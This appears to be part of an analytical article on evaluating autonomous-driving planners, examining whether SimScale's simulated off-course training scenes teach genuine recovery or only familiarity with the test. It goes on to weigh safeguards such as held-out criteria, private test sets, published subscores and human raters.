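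The study has other limits. Its confidence intervals reflect variation between scenes and drives but not between training runs, and other traffic repeated its recorded motion. Zhu and colleagues also did not establish why NoRD and TOAD kept their gains. NoRD can choose only from a fixed set of human-derived paths, and TOAD penalizes discomfort and departures from its original plan. Either restriction might protect against over-optimization, but testing this would require removing the restriction.

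### Does SimScale teach recovery or familiarity with the test?

SimScale adds simulated off-course driving to about 100,000 real training scenes. Tian and colleagues move the car to a new position, render its camera views and generate a path for the planner to learn from. They produced 147,000 scenes in which the path leads back to where the human driver was four seconds later, and 237,000 in which PDM-Closed chooses the path.

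Their headline gain of 8.6 points on navhard comes from the PDM-Closed scenes, and the planner there learned only from the scores of possible paths. The recovery scenes gave smaller gains:

| Planner | EPDMS on navhard | Change in Stage 1 | Change in Stage 2 | Change on navtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 → 29.8 | −0.6 | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 30.4 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
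| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 → 43.0 | +2.7 | +3.5 | +1.1 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 → 46.4 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +0.5 |

These scores aren't comparable with the March 2026 leaderboard, because Tian and colleagues used a set of 244 initial and 4,164 artificial views.

The training scenes closely resemble the test scenes. Both place the car up to 2 m to the side in steps of 0.5 m, with rows 5 m apart and headings within 20 degrees of the human's. Both use Gaussian splatting based on the same reconstruction method. Planners might therefore score better in Stage 2 by learning to process this kind of image or to handle these particular offsets.

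Getting used to artificial images probably explains only a small part of the gains. In Cao and colleagues' rendering check, artificial images at the recorded positions lowered LTF's score by only 1.3 points, so adapting to them should add little more than that, whereas LTF gained 7.1 points in Stage 2. But the check doesn't cover distortions that appear only when the camera moves off the recorded path, and a planner could have learned to cope with those too.

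Navtest uses real images, so familiarity with rendering can't explain the gains there. But its cars start on course, so the gains show only that the extra scenes improved ordinary driving. Stage 2 lane keeping is more relevant to recovery, and it rose for all four planners, from 47.9% to 53.8% for LTF and from 46.4% to 53.8% for DiffusionDrive. However, DiffusionDrive's drivable-area result in Stage 2 fell from 72.8 to 67.7, so it left the road more often.

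The most useful control would be a planner trained on equally many artificial images from the human driver's positions. If its Stage 2 score rose as much as that of a planner trained on the off-course scenes, familiarity with artificial images would explain the gain. Any further gain from the off-course scenes would come from learning to handle displacement.

A second control would keep the trained planner and change the test. The tester could start it 0.75 or 2.5 m off course, offsets that SimScale's grid doesn't include, and render the views with a different method. A few real photographs would be better still. A safety driver could hold a test car at several offsets on an empty road while its cameras record, and the tester could score the paths the planner produces from those images.

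Rowe and colleagues' self-play planners learned from simple drawings and real photographs, and their Stage 2 lane keeping improved by 10 to 14 points. This shows that planners can do better on the off-course views without training on the kind of rendering used in them. This indirect evidence makes it more plausible that SimScale's planners also learned some real recovery.

### Safeguards and their costs

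A tester can use held-out criteria, which measure behaviour that developers don't train on, such as the car's distance from the lane centre after eight seconds or its peak jerk. If the main score rises while these measures get worse, there is reason to doubt the gain. This protection is temporary, since developers can start training on a criterion once they know about it. Keeping the criterion secret prevents this but makes it hard for developers to understand a bad result.

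Keeping the offsets and disturbances private makes it harder to train a planner for the exact test. Adding new offsets to existing scenes takes fairly little computing because the tester can reuse the reconstructions and render only the new images, but reconstructing 225 new scenes at one to two hours each would take 225 to 450 hours. However, outside researchers can't reproduce results on a private set, and repeated submissions gradually reveal what works. The organisers could limit the number of entries and publish each set once they have replaced it.

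Publishing every subscore for Stage 1 and Stage 2 takes almost no extra work, and it revealed both ZTRS's low progress and ReCogDrive's failure to improve off course. Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting continuous measurements alongside pass rates and checking whether gains hold with a different controller. However, readers have to compare about 20 numbers per planner, and some differences will be due to chance. Choosing a few important subscores before the test would help.

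Human raters could watch pairs of recoveries from the same start and choose the one they would rather ride in. They could catch a pointless stop or a frightening merge that breaks no rule. If 12 planners each drove 200 starts and three people spent 20 seconds on each clip, the work would take 40 hours in total. However, raters may prefer smooth driving to safe driving, and they can't easily judge a gap to another car from a video. Their ratings would therefore work best for finding cases where the automatic score looks wrong, which engineers could then examine in detail.
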